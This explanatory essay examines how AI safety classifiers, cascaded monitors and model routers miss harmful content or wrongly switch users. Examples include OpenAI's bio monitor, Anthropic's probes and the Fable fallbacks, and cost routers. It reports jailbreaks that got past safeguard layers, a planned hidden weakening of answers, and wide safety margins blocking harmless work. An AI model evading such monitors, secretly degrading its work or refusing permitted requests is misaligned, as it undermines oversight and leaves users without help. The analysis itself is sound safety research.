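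Many of those 40 would be harmless. Someone who asks in Hinglish "Dahi jamane ke liye kitna starter daalun?" ("How much starter should I add to set yoghurt?") is asking about growing bacteria, but classifying the question as cooking does no harm. Under the 0.95 rule, that miss counts as much as a missed question about a dangerous virus.

The labels add another uncertainty. OpenAI calls them "synthetic", which presumably means software assigned them. If the labelling software and the classifier miss the same biology messages, those misses don't lower the classifier's score, because the test doesn't count the messages as biology. Suppose 100 of 1,000 biology messages are in Hinglish and neither program recognises any as biology. If the classifier finds 864 of the other 900, its measured recall is 0.96, but its true recall is 0.864. OpenAI's experts labelled the second stage's test by hand,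 which avoids this problem.

### Multiplying the two stages

A dangerous message has to pass both stages of a cascade to be caught: the first must send it on, and the second must recognise the danger. Suppose there are $N$ dangerous messages. If the first stage passes on a share $r_1$ of them, the second receives $N r_1$. If the second catches a share $r_2$ of what it receives, the cascade catches $N r_1 r_2$ in all. Dividing by $N$ gives the recall of the whole cascade:

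$$R = r_1 \times r_2$$

Since $r_2$ can't be more than 1, $R$ can't be more than $r_1$, however good the reasoning model is.

With OpenAI's figures, the product is $0.960 \times 0.838 \approx 0.80$. Out of 1,000 dangerous messages, the classifier would drop 40, the reasoning model would miss about 156 of the remaining 960, and the monitor would catch about 804. Only about a fifth of the misses would come from the topic classifier.

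This result is only illustrative, because the two figures come from different tests. The hard cases for the reasoning model included borderline questions on which experts might hesitate and attacks that had got past an earlier version of the model, so its recall on typical dangerous content is probably higher than 0.838.

A bigger problem is that 0.960 is the classifier's recall on all biology, while $r_1$ in the formula is its recall on dangerous biology. Suppose that 100 out of 100,000 biology messages are dangerous. The classifier misses 4,000 of the 100,000, and those could include all of the dangerous messages or none of them. Whenever dangerous messages make up less than 4% of biology, the classifier could miss every one and still have an overall recall of 0.960. Dangerous messages may be easier to recognise than average, since detailed laboratory questions tend to contain technical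 terms. But they may also be harder, because some senders have a reason to hide the subject and others write in a language that the classifier handles badly.

The formula also requires $r_2$ to be measured on messages that the first stage passed on. If OpenAI tested the reasoning model separately, as its description suggests, the right value of $r_2$ depends on how many messages both stages miss. Overlap raises the cascade's recall, because the classifier then drops messages that the reasoning model would have missed anyway. Suppose both published recalls applied to the same 1,000 dangerous messages, so that the stages would miss 40 and 162 of them when run separately. The cascade would miss 162 if the 40 were all among the 162, and 202 if no message were in both groups. Its recall would be between 0.798 and 0.838, so the overlap makes little difference.

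### Later chances to catch a missed message

At each turn, OpenAI's monitor scans the user's message, the agent's calls to outside tools and the final output. If the classifier misses a question, it can still flag the answer, and blocking the answer is enough to prevent the harm.

These extra checks help less if they miss the same conversations. If each of three checks misses 4% of dangerous conversations, and the misses are independent, about 6 in 100,000 dangerous conversations get past all three. If the misses coincide completely, 4,000 do. Overlap slightly helped the cascade, but it greatly weakens a system in which any one of several checks can stop a message.

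Repeated checks help most when the later text differs from the earlier text. For example, a chatbot might answer a short Hinglish question about a laboratory method with a long English reply full of technical terms, which would be much easier for a topic classifier to label. If the chatbot replies in Hinglish, the reply is hard to label for the same reason as the question.

As another safeguard, OpenAI trained the agent itself to refuse help with weapons and to keep its answers about dual-use biology general. With no monitor running, the agent responded safely to 87.9% of difficult prompts from red-teamers with doctorates relevant to biosafety (red-teamers attack a system to find its weaknesses), and to 96.9% of risky prompts resembling real traffic.

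The first of these figures implies 121 unsafe answers to 1,000 difficult prompts. If a monitor with a recall of 0.80 missed dangerous content independently of the agent's mistakes, about 24 of the 121 answers would reach the user. In the worst case, the monitor would miss every conversation in which the agent failed to refuse, and all 121 would reach the user.

OpenAI also reviews accounts, using automated systems and biology experts, and bans people who seek help with biological weapons. This fits the company's expectation that an attacker would have to keep asking for weeks or months. If each dangerous message had an independent 80% chance of being flagged, someone who sent five would have about a 3 in 10,000 chance of escaping notice. The calculation doesn't hold if the classifier misses that person's messages for the same reason each time, such as the language they write in. When OpenAI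 tested its account checks on two days of red-teaming traffic, every active red-teamer entered the queue for human review, and staff banned the accounts.

Account review is much less useful for harms that can follow from a single conversation. The student in Delhi may send only one message about not wanting to live. A biology classifier should not flag that message, but one that selects messages for a closer self-harm check would have to catch it the first time.

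### How well the layers worked together

Early tests supported the idea that the layers catch one another's misses, although no layer was perfect. FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, spent 40 hours attacking ChatGPT agent and found three weaknesses, each of which let attacks past some of the defences but not all. According to OpenAI's account of this work, the agent's safety relied heavily on monitoring during its reasoning and use of tools, which could make the monitor "a potential single point of failure".

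In August 2025, OpenAI reused the same two monitoring models for GPT-5 and repeated the earlier figures without retesting them. It did report new evidence about the whole system, from a public contest run by the security company Gray Swan. Participants submitted 277 successful jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its safety rules. OpenAI sorted these into six types and examined ten examples of each. The output monitor would have blocked 58 of the 60, and the other two were grading mistakes.

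This is good evidence that the monitor and the model did not fail together on those attacks. The UK government's AI Security Institute, which had unusual access to the system's design, did find one jailbreak that evaded every layer. OpenAI said it was fixing the weakness and that developing the attack would have led to a ban. Because the contest tested deliberate attacks, it provides little evidence about how the system handles a sincere question in an unfamiliar mixture of languages.

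OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) describes a wider first stage that covers cybersecurity as well as biology. For the two larger GPT-5.6 models, this stage combines an updated version of the older topic classifier with activation classifiers, which examine the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. Content goes to the reasoning model if any classifier flags it, so the first stage drops a message only if every classifier misses it. This should raise recall but also lead to more unnecessary checks.

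OpenAI also changed what it measured, running the whole cascade on high-risk examples and reporting how many the cascade caught. This avoids multiplying figures from different tests. The last column below is calculated, and shows what two checks would catch together if their misses were independent.

| Subject | Prompt check | Response check | Overall | Overall, if misses were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
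| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% | 98.7% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% | 94.9% |

OpenAI does not define "overall", but it probably means that at least one check caught the conversation, because both overall figures are higher than either check's own figure and so cannot be averages. If so, and if all the figures come from the same conversations, the two checks' misses overlapped heavily. The response check missed 20.2% of the cybersecurity examples. Of those 20.2 percentage points, the prompt check caught less than one, but it would have caught about 15 if its misses had been independent of the response check's. In biology, the prompt check caught about half of what the response check missed, but would have caught nearly nine-tenths if the misses had been independent.

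The cascade caught 94.8% of the biology examples, so on the same reading, the topic classifiers never passed on at most 5.2% of them. For cybersecurity, the limit is 19.4%. The actual losses may be much smaller, since the reasoning model also makes mistakes.

Some of the test examples came from real traffic and from OpenAI's investigations. If the existing classifiers helped to find them, the test would contain too few of the conversations those classifiers overlook. OpenAI also added synthetic examples to cover behaviour it had not observed in real use. The published recall figures are not broken down by stage or language, so the average could hide a weak result on Hinglish.

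OpenAI trains the model's refusals separately from the classifiers, "to decorrelate our safeguards", so that they are less likely to make the same mistakes. That should help when a mistake comes from a quirk of one training set. It would help less if all the training sets contained very little mixed-language text.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) described the same two-stage monitor with the same rule for passing content on. The larger reported change was in the model. Without the monitor, Astra responded safely to 99.8% of the most severe biology prompts in OpenAI's test, up from 94.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the earlier family, and to 97.0% of dual-use prompts, up from 91.1%. When the model refuses more reliably, a miss by the topic classifier is less dangerous, even if the classifier itself hasn't improved.

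SecureBio, an outside biosecurity organisation, tested Astra with safeguards in place and found that it refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It answered 95.3% of harmless requests, down from 99%. Some of the answers to the other 17.1% of harmful requests may not have been dangerous, because SecureBio had noted in its earlier assessment that answers other than refusals vary a good deal in risk. The result also doesn't show whether a topic classifier, the reasoning model or Astra itself was responsible for each miss.

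### A first stage that looks for harm

Anthropic uses a cascade whose first stage looks for signs of an attack instead of a topic. Its earlier system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), had no such screening stage and used one classifier to check prompts and another to check responses. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, that system raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. It also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

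*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reduced both costs with a cascade. In the first version, a small classifier screened every exchange and passed about 10% to a classifier that used roughly three times as much compute. If the larger classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the first stage uses about 0.33 units per exchange and the second adds about 0.10 on average. The first stage therefore accounts for about 77% of the total, so the way to save more was to reduce its compute.

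The later version replaces the small classifier with a linear probe, a weighted sum of the protected model's internal activations. The model computes these activations anyway while writing its answer, so the probe adds almost no computation. In a trial on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the closer check, and the full system flagged 0.05% for refusal. Only about one in 110 of the exchanges sent to the closer check would have ended in a refusal.

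Whether the first stage screens for topic or for harm affects which dangerous messages it is likely to miss. A topic classifier should send a calmly worded dangerous question to the closer check as long as the biology in it is obvious, but it also sends a lot of homework. Anthropic's probe can filter out the homework, but it has to make a rough estimate of danger before the better classifier runs. Cunningham and colleagues do not report the probe's recall on dangerous messages in ordinary traffic, so we can't tell from their results which design misses fewer.

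The red-teaming tested the complete path. In about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours, red-teamers found one serious weakness, and no attack got answers to all eight target questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. An earlier cascade without the probe had also done well in this kind of test, but experts working outside the programme later broke it with considerable effort and automated tools.

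Cunningham and colleagues also ranked the same jailbreak attempts by each classifier's score and compared the rankings. The probe's ranking matched a separate text classifier's less closely than two separate text classifiers' rankings matched each other, even though all of them were trained on similar examples. Averaging the probe's score with one text classifier's stopped more attacks than averaging the scores of two text classifiers, and it used less compute. This suggests that a second check adds more if it uses a different kind of evidence from the first.

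In the finished system, though, the text classifier runs only if the probe's score crosses a threshold, so it cannot correct a probe score that is wrongly below it. When both run, the final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the text classifier's. The probe keeps scoring as the answer grows, which gives it many chances to cross the threshold, but it probably misses the same kinds of content each time.

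Google DeepMind's version makes the finality explicit. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested cascades for requests to help with cyberattacks. With a probe score $p$ and two thresholds, $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$, the decision is:

$$\text{decision} = \begin{cases} \text{harmless} & \text{if } p \le \tau_1 \\ \text{ask the language model} & \text{if } \tau_1 < p < \tau_2 \\ \text{harmful} & \text{if } p \ge \tau_2 \end{cases}$$

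The larger model judges only the prompts the probe is unsure about. Sending it about 8% of prompts gave a lower error than either the probe or the larger model alone, although the uncertainty was wide. The error measure counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, a very different priority from OpenAI's minimum recall. In this design, a dangerous prompt that gets a confidently low score never reaches the larger model, just as a prompt with the wrong topic label never reaches the closer check.

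A probe can also be confidently wrong about a whole kind of text. Kramár and colleagues trained a linear probe on short prompts. It missed 13.7% of short attacks in their test but 99.1% of attacks inside very long prompts. If a cascade sent only the prompts this probe flagged to its second stage, it would catch fewer than 1% of the long attacks, however good the second stage was. A lower threshold would send on more of these attacks, but also more harmless prompts. A redesigned probe, also trained only on short prompts, missed 3.0% of the long attacks. These tests varied length rather than language, but a first stage trained on little Hinglish could fail on it in the same way.

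## What goes wrong when a safety router switches the model or the policy?

A safety router can switch people who don't need it, miss people who do, or switch people without telling them. How serious each mistake is depends on where the router sends the message. ChatGPT's router for emotional conversations sent messages to a model that OpenAI expected to respond more carefully, so a missed switch was the more serious error. The routers that OpenAI and Anthropic use for hacking and biology send messages to a less capable model, so a false alarm gives a paying customer worse help. A topic classifier's false alarm only triggers a closer check, but a router's false alarm changes the answer the user gets.

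### ChatGPT's switch for sensitive messages

GPT-5 launched in August 2025 with a router that chose between quick chat models and slower reasoning models. On 2 September, OpenAI announced that the router would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the person had selected. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) explains that, in the company's tests, reasoning models followed safety guidelines more consistently and were harder to manipulate.

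By 28 September OpenAI was testing the system and users had noticed. In a statement reposted by Willison (2025), Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, acknowledged "strong reactions" to responses from GPT-4o, an older model. Turley explained that ChatGPT might switch models when a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics". The switch applied to one message at a time, and ChatGPT would name the active model if the user asked.

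That trigger is much broader than acute distress. A message about a dead pet or a difficult mother is emotional, but few people would want a different model for it. Turley did not describe the complaints or say how many of the switched messages were harmless. But even a fairly accurate router would have annoyed many people, because it decided anew for each message. If it wrongly switched 1% of harmless messages, and its mistakes were independent, a chat of 40 harmless messages would have a 33% chance of at least one unnecessary switch.

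Routing each message separately also creates more chances to miss someone. Suppose the student in Delhi sends three messages about not wanting to live, and the router has an 80% chance of detecting each one. All three reach the more careful model only about half the time. The third might be just "haan, shayad" ("yes, maybe"), which is a sign of distress only when read with the first two. OpenAI designed the router to use the conversation's context, which should help, but neither its announcement nor Turley's statement includes a figure for recall.

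The September plan relied on the advantages of slower models, but the destination changed within weeks. In October, according to OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025), GPT-5 Instant, a faster model, would answer these messages for people who had selected the automatic setting or a non-reasoning model, so that help came more quickly.

About four months after launching the router, OpenAI removed it for free users and for subscribers on the $5 plan. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, which relays reporting by WIRED, cites a source who attributed the removal to a fall in daily users, because reasoning models could take minutes to respond. The router had also increased costs by raising the share of free users who used reasoning models from under 1% to 7%. OpenAI said these users preferred the standard chat. Removing the router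 also ended the automatic forwarding of messages that showed psychological distress. OpenAI justified this by saying that the new default model, GPT-5.2 Instant, scored better on safety benchmarks.

The justification could be sound. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the router recognises 80% of distress messages, the careful model handles 95% of those well, and the old default model handles 80% of the missed ones well. People in distress then get a good response 92% of the time. A new default model that handles 93% of these messages well would do slightly better without a router. The people whose messages the router used to miss, perhaps including the student, would gain most, because their chance of a good response would rise from 80% to 93%. However, a benchmark written in standard English would not measure how well GPT-5.2 Instant handles Hinglish. Free users may also have lost less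 than the word "removed" suggests, because by October the router was already sending many of these messages to an Instant model.

Still, a single component had come to serve two purposes, so when OpenAI made a product decision about waiting times, it also removed a safety function.

### Coding requests sent to GPT-5.2

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026. The model could also help people break into computers, so OpenAI ran classifiers to detect suspicious activity. In *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), OpenAI warned that while it adjusted the classifiers, they might affect legitimate developers. A request such as "find vulnerabilities in my code" could come from someone fixing a program or planning to attack it.

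A week later, a developer on a paid plan noticed that Codex had become much slower and felt different. The developer turned on detailed logs and found the model listed as GPT-5.2, although they had been working with GPT-5.3-Codex. They posted the log on the forum Hacker News under the title *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026). According to a later comment in the thread, the switch came back even after the user had verified their identity with OpenAI, which was supposed to restore access.

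OpenAI apparently didn't yet notify users when it rerouted them. In *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, a user who complained of "false triggers" pasted text that seems to come from the company, though the post doesn't show where it first appeared. According to the text, OpenAI would introduce notifications "to make users aware that they are being rerouted", and rerouting would work differently for developers whose own programs call the model through the API, OpenAI's interface for software. Their requests would fail with the error code `cyber_policy`. If the text is genuine, these programs got a clear refusal, while people using the app got an older model under the newer one's name.

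The cause is unclear from the log, because a correct flag on risky work, a false alarm and a software fault would all produce the same entry. One commenter blamed a bug that had flagged some users by mistake and that OpenAI had since fixed. OpenAI's post came a week before the log, so it could not have explained the incident. None of these accounts includes the number of people affected.

The forum text also suggests that an error could outlast the request that caused it. OpenAI could temporarily withdraw access to GPT-5.3-Codex once suspicious activity in a customer's traffic passed certain thresholds. A developer who fixed a security hole in the morning could therefore lose the better model while working on page layouts that afternoon. ChatGPT's emotional router, by contrast, could switch back at the next message.

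### Fable 5's fallback to Opus 4.8

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. On the same day it released Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of vetted partners. Fable's classifiers detect requests about cybersecurity, about biology and chemistry, and about distillation, which means training another model on Fable's outputs to copy its abilities. When a classifier flags a request in Anthropic's apps, the next most capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user sees a notice. Anthropic reported that this happened in under 5% of sessions on average, and argued that an answer from Opus was far better than a refusal.

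Developers who use the API get a refusal by default, with a category that explains it, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). They can choose to have Opus answer instead.

Many of the unnecessary switches were deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", a band of probably harmless requests that the classifiers block anyway. Anthropic made this margin wider for Fable than for any earlier model. In biology it blocked almost everything, because waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Someone who asked Fable to interpret a blood test could therefore get an answer from Opus 4.8 even though the router was working as intended, so any error was in the policy.

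On 7 August, Anthropic narrowed the biology classifier by rewriting the rules behind it with advice from experts, producing new training examples and retraining it. Anthropic reported in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that this cut biology fallbacks, in which a weaker model handles the request instead of Fable, by about 85% in its tests. Questions about virology, toxicology and the design of molecules still fall back, now to the newer Opus 5. Anthropic said it had verified that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" on dangerous requests, but the announcement gives no figure for recall, so readers can't tell whether it misses more of them than the old one did.

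On 12 June, the US government placed export controls on both models after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable's safeguards. Anthropic then suspended access for everyone. Before Fable returned on 1 July, Anthropic trained a new, stricter cybersecurity classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

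It's unclear how much safety those extra false alarms added. Amazon's researchers had got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that showed how to exploit one. In Anthropic's own tests, Opus 4.8 could do both. A fallback to Opus 4.8 withholds only the abilities that Fable has and Opus lacks, so for the work described in Amazon's report, the switch mostly changed which model did it. This is consistent with Anthropic's stated aim of preventing "uniquely dangerous behaviors", and the stricter classifier may also stop requests that are more serious.

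The average of under 5% of sessions also says little about any particular user. If biologists accounted for 2% of sessions and hit the fallback every time, the average could still be below 5%. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, collects the experience of outside testers:

- Artificial Analysis recorded a fallback on roughly 8% of the tasks in its main index, mostly science questions.
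- The team behind Agents' Last Exam, a test of long computer tasks, reported refusals on about 35% of tasks.
- Vals AI found that Fable refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions.

These tests contain far more science than ordinary traffic does, and they count tasks instead of sessions, so they don't contradict Anthropic's figure.

A fallback can make a model harder to measure. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable scored 93.18% when Vals AI let Opus answer the refused questions and 55.56% when it counted refusals as failures. Vals AI's overall index fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%, so a developer who checked just the index would have missed the much larger difference on GPQA Diamond.

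Even a disclosed switch can go unnoticed. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, recorded the change of model in a separate log event rather than in the answer, so testers had to search the logs to find out which model had responded. A company whose software stores only the answers would have the same problem.

Text that the user didn't write can also trigger a fallback. Opus 5's cybersecurity fallback, which switches to Opus 4.8, triggers less often than Fable's. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, also from DeepLearning.AI, the fallback's checks cover everything the model reads, including files, search results and the output of connected tools. A developer could be switched to Opus 4.8 because of a security warning in a file they had never opened.

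Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes a newer model that still sends many flagged cybersecurity and biology queries to less capable models. Teams whose legitimate work suffers can apply for adjusted safeguards.

### Visible and invisible safeguards

At launch, Fable had one more safeguard, for requests about building the most advanced language models. It did not switch models or notify users. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the system card's original wording, which Anthropic has since replaced. Under that wording, Fable would keep answering, but Anthropic would make it less effective. Anthropic could alter the user's prompt, add a "steering vector" (a set of numbers that shifts the model's internal activations in a chosen direction), or apply a small amount of extra training. In effect, a classifier chose between two versions of Fable, and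 users could not tell which one they had.

Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. It worried that Fable would help other developers build equally dangerous systems without equivalent safeguards. Its terms already banned using Claude to develop competing models, and the company argued that a technical barrier would hold back those most willing to break the terms.

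Critics reacted fiercely. Fortune (2026) reported that they felt a tool should either do what its user asks or tell the user that it won't. By 11 June, Anthropic had replaced the hidden safeguard with a visible fallback to Opus. The system card's list of changes includes the new behaviour but doesn't explain the reversal. The nearest thing to a reason is Anthropic's statement to WIRED, quoted in Willison (2026), *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*: "We made the wrong tradeoff and we apologize for not getting the balance right."

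Notifying users involves a trade-off, because a determined rival who sees the notice learns that a classifier has caught the request and can then change approach or move to another company's model. Quietly weakening the answer reveals less and may waste the rival's time. If the classifier were almost never wrong and the harm were catastrophic, that could be a strong argument for secrecy.

But with so little traffic affected, even rare false alarms would matter. If the classifier wrongly triggered on one harmless request in 10,000, false alarms would make up about a third of the 0.03%. A researcher whose request was wrongly flagged would get subtly worse code with no reason to distrust it, and might abandon a good idea because the experiment failed. With a visible fallback, the researcher could use another model or complain, and complaints would help the company find its classifier's mistakes.

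*Notes on Inference Integrity*, from the research organisation Forethought, makes a broader objection. Anthropic's published constitution commits Claude to helping as well as it can or being open about where it falls short. The hidden safeguard worked against that commitment, but the constitution stayed the same. Forethought argues that a company could use the same machinery to make a model less honest on one subject, or for one political party or person, and that outsiders would struggle to detect it. Governments could also put pressure on a company that had built the machinery. Forethought therefore wants companies to pledge not to use undisclosed interventions of this kind, and to extend their published standards from the model to the whole system around it.

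Anthropic disclosed its safeguard, though only deep in a 319-page document, so the case is less sinister than the ones Forethought fears. The company had also written that it was uncertain how severe the risk was. That makes secrecy hard to defend here, because users would have faced a definite disadvantage in return for a benefit whose size Anthropic itself could not estimate. Willison welcomed the change to a visible safeguard but would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of restriction.

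### A router that chooses rules by age

A router can also keep the same model and change the rules it follows. In its October 2025 document, OpenAI described a system that predicts whether a ChatGPT user is under 18. Users it classifies as under 18 get a more protected version, which reduces graphic content, viral challenges, sexual, romantic or violent roleplay, and material about extreme beauty ideals. If the system is unsure or has too little information, it fails closed by choosing the under-18 version. Adults can verify their age to get the adult features back.

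| | The system predicts "adult" | The system predicts "under 18", or is unsure |
|---|---|---|
| The user is an adult | The adult version, as intended | Restricted content until the adult proves their age |
| The user is a teenager | The adult version, without the default protections | The protected version, as intended |

The document gives no error rates, so the numbers in this example are hypothetical. Suppose 100,000 of 1,000,000 users are teenagers, and the system recognises 90% of them and wrongly restricts 5% of adults. Then 10,000 teenagers get the adult version and 45,000 adults get the protected one, where adults make up a third of users.

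Whether that is a reasonable balance depends on how bad each mistake is. Let $p$ be the estimated probability that a user is under 18, $C_T$ the cost of giving a teenager the adult version and $C_A$ the cost of restricting an adult. Choosing the protected version does less expected harm when

$$p > \frac{C_A}{C_A + C_T}$$

If the first mistake is nine times as bad as the second, the threshold is 10%. The system should then restrict someone who has an 88% chance of being an adult. That person may reasonably feel insulted and may not want to hand over identity documents to discuss a novel with a violent plot.

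An error in age prediction also lasts longer than one in ChatGPT's emotional router, because the prediction describes the user and could affect every conversation until someone corrects it. Adults mistaken for minors have a reason to report the error, but a 15-year-old given the adult version has much less, so a company that judged the system by complaints would hear mostly about restricted adults. Parental controls offer some protection even when the prediction is wrong. When a parent links a teenager's account, age-appropriate rules apply by default, but this helps only if the parent knows about the feature and the teenager accepts the link.

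### Why cost-saving routers overlook risk

The routers discussed so far all had a safety purpose, but many model routers exist only to save money, sending easy questions to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive one. Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin (2025), in *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?*, tested where such routers send dangerous requests. They ran 50 plainly harmful prompts from AdvBench, a standard safety test, through three open-source routers and two commercial ones from Amazon Bedrock. For comparison, they also ran simple sums, which the cheaper model could do just as well.

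| Router | Harmful prompts sent to the stronger model | Simple sums sent to the stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source, matrix factorisation | 4% | 100% |
| Open-source, BERT classifier | 8% | 98% |
| Open-source, language-model classifier | 48% | 100% |
| Bedrock, choosing between Anthropic models | 10% | 64% |
| Bedrock, choosing between Meta models | 69% | 70% |
| Random choice | 50% | 50% |

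Four of the five routers sent most of the harmful prompts to the weaker model, and three of those sent at least 90%. The same routers sent arithmetic questions to the expensive model. Kassem and colleagues concluded that the routers often relied on a question's category, such as "maths" or "code", instead of its difficulty.

With the open-source routers, Kassem and colleagues used a weaker model, Mistral-7B, which complied with every plainly harmful prompt, and a stronger one, GPT-4o, which refused them all. With the matrix-factorisation router, about 96% of the prompts would therefore have got a harmful answer, compared with none if GPT-4o had answered everything. Prompts written to persuade GPT-4o still succeeded 60% of the time. Kassem and colleagues did not report how the weaker Bedrock models responded, so sending a prompt to one of them was not necessarily dangerous. All these models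 are now old, and the test used only 50 prompts.

The neglect of risk follows from what such a router tries to achieve. Kassem and colleagues write the goal as a choice of router $R$ that maximises

$$\lambda\,Q(R) - C(R)$$

where $Q$ is the quality of the responses, $C$ is their cost and $\lambda$ sets how much quality is worth. Nothing in the formula represents harm. The open-source routers learned about quality from 80,000 comparisons in which people chose the better of two models' responses, plus 120,000 comparisons generated with the help of GPT-4. From these, a router learns to predict how likely the stronger model is to win.

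For a harmful request, that prediction can easily be low. If both models refuse, neither refusal is much better than the other, so the weaker model seems good enough. If the stronger model refuses and the weaker one complies, some people may even prefer the weaker model's response. The training data also seems to have played a part, since of 48 harmful prompts that went to the weaker model, 45 closely resembled examples the router had learned from. Small changes in wording could also change the routers' choices, which someone could exploit.

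The same formula would also mishandle the student's message, which carries a different kind of risk. Almost any model can produce a fluent, friendly reply to "can you just talk to me for a bit". Suppose the cheap model's reply has a quality of 0.80 and a cost of 0.1, the expensive model's has a quality of 0.85 and a cost of 1, and $\lambda$ is 10. The cheap model scores 7.9 and the expensive one 7.5, so the router sends the message to the cheap model.

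A third term, $-\mu H$, can be added to the score, where $H$ is the probability of a harmful response and $\mu$ is its weight. If the cheap model mishandles 10% of such messages and the expensive one 2%, and $\mu$ is 20, the scores become 5.9 and 7.1, and the expensive model answers. For a question about spelling, $H$ is close to zero for both models, so the cheap one still wins and the saving remains. But the router must estimate $H$ for each message before either model has responded. To estimate it correctly for the student's message, the router would have to recognise the danger in the Hindi half of the sentence.

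## Why do ordinary accuracy figures miss these errors?

Ordinary accuracy figures miss routing errors because they mostly cover large groups, correctly routed content and decisions that somebody has already checked. A misrouted message in a less common dialect often belongs to none of these categories. A company can therefore publish a recall of 96% in good faith while its checks miss most of the harmful content in one dialect.

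### Averages hide small groups

Suppose 3% of the harmful messages that a product receives are in a dialect. Its checks catch 98.5% of the other harmful messages but only 15% of those in the dialect. Overall recall is the average of the two, weighted by size:

$$0.97 \times 0.985 + 0.03 \times 0.15 \approx 0.96$$

If an update halved the dialect's recall to 7.5%, the overall figure would fall by about 0.2 percentage points, which a team could easily attribute to chance.

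An audit of the social network Bluesky shows how much the weighting matters. In *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026) rechecked 1,000 posts that Bluesky's default moderation service had labelled in 2025, about 111 for each of nine kinds of harm. They agreed that 83.7% of the posts were unsafe. The figure was 100% for "porn" and 50.9% for "rude", though the figure for "rude" may be too low because the annotators judged replies without seeing the posts they answered.

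The 83.7% average gives each of the nine labels about the same weight. Because "porn" accounts for 71% of the labels Bluesky applied that year and "rude" for only 2%, weighting the labels by frequency raises the average to about 95% without making the "rude" labels any more accurate.

Splitting the figures by group helps only if each group is large enough to measure. In a separate random sample of 1,000 Bluesky posts, the annotators found 27 unsafe ones. If 3% of unsafe posts were in a dialect, a sample of that size would contain fewer than one unsafe dialect post on average. Finding 30 such posts would take a random sample of about 37,000.

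Totals can also mislead a team about where to look. In *High-Coverage Blind Spots in Online Abuse Monitoring* (2026), the 25 accounts with the most flagged replies accounted for 75.56% of all flagged replies. When 25 accounts were chosen instead by the share of replies flagged, their flagging rate on held-out test data was about 1.85 times as high as the first group's. A team that reported only the 75.56% coverage would not know that it had left out accounts where abuse was more concentrated.

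### Figures sorted by the predicted language

Reporting results for each language can still hide these errors, because a platform often knows a post's language only from its detector. Posts that the detector mislabels then count towards the wrong language.

Suppose a platform receives 100,000 harmful posts in a large language and catches 90% of them. It also receives 1,000 harmful posts in a dialect. The language detector labels 600 of these correctly, and the dialect's filter catches 540 of them. The detector labels the other 400 as the large language, whose filter catches only 40 of them.

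| How the report sorts posts | Group | Harmful posts | Caught | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By predicted language | Large language | 100,400 | 90,040 | 0.897 |
| By predicted language | Dialect | 600 | 540 | 0.900 |
| By actual language | Large language | 100,000 | 90,000 | 0.900 |
| By actual language | Dialect | 1,000 | 580 | 0.580 |

In the report sorted by predicted language, the two filters appear to work about equally well. The 400 misrouted posts lower the large language's recall by only 0.003 and don't appear in the dialect's figures. Worse language detection could even raise the dialect's reported recall. If the detector mislabeled the short and mixed-language posts that the dialect's filter handles worst, only the easier posts would remain in the dialect's figures.

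The EU's Digital Services Act could produce reports like this, because it requires very large platforms to break down the accuracy of their automated moderation by official EU language. Checkstep, which sells moderation software, points out that a platform must track the language of each item to do so. On a large platform, a detector will often have to supply that language label. The Act also doesn't require separate figures for Arabic, Turkish or Hindi, which are not official EU languages, or for their dialects.

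*Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026) explains that the law doesn't define "accuracy" either. A platform could report the share of its decisions that it did not overturn after users complained, and it could then improve the figure by rejecting more complaints. If a Palestinian user appealed against a wrongful removal and a reviewer misread the dialect and rejected the appeal, the removal would count as a correct decision.

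The first transparency reports under a common EU template covered the second half of 2025. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) found problems with formatting, timeliness, consistency and completeness across the eight platforms it examined, so outsiders would struggle to check even the figures the law requires.

### Few people check what the router let through

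To measure recall, someone has to find the harmful content that the checks missed. Reviewers mostly see content that software flagged or users reported, so they rarely label anything else.

Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) gives an example from a lending company. The company learned whether an applicant would repay only if a loan officer approved the application. It had no repayment records for refused applicants, so nobody could tell which refusals were mistakes. In moderation, the missing records are those for posts that the system let through.

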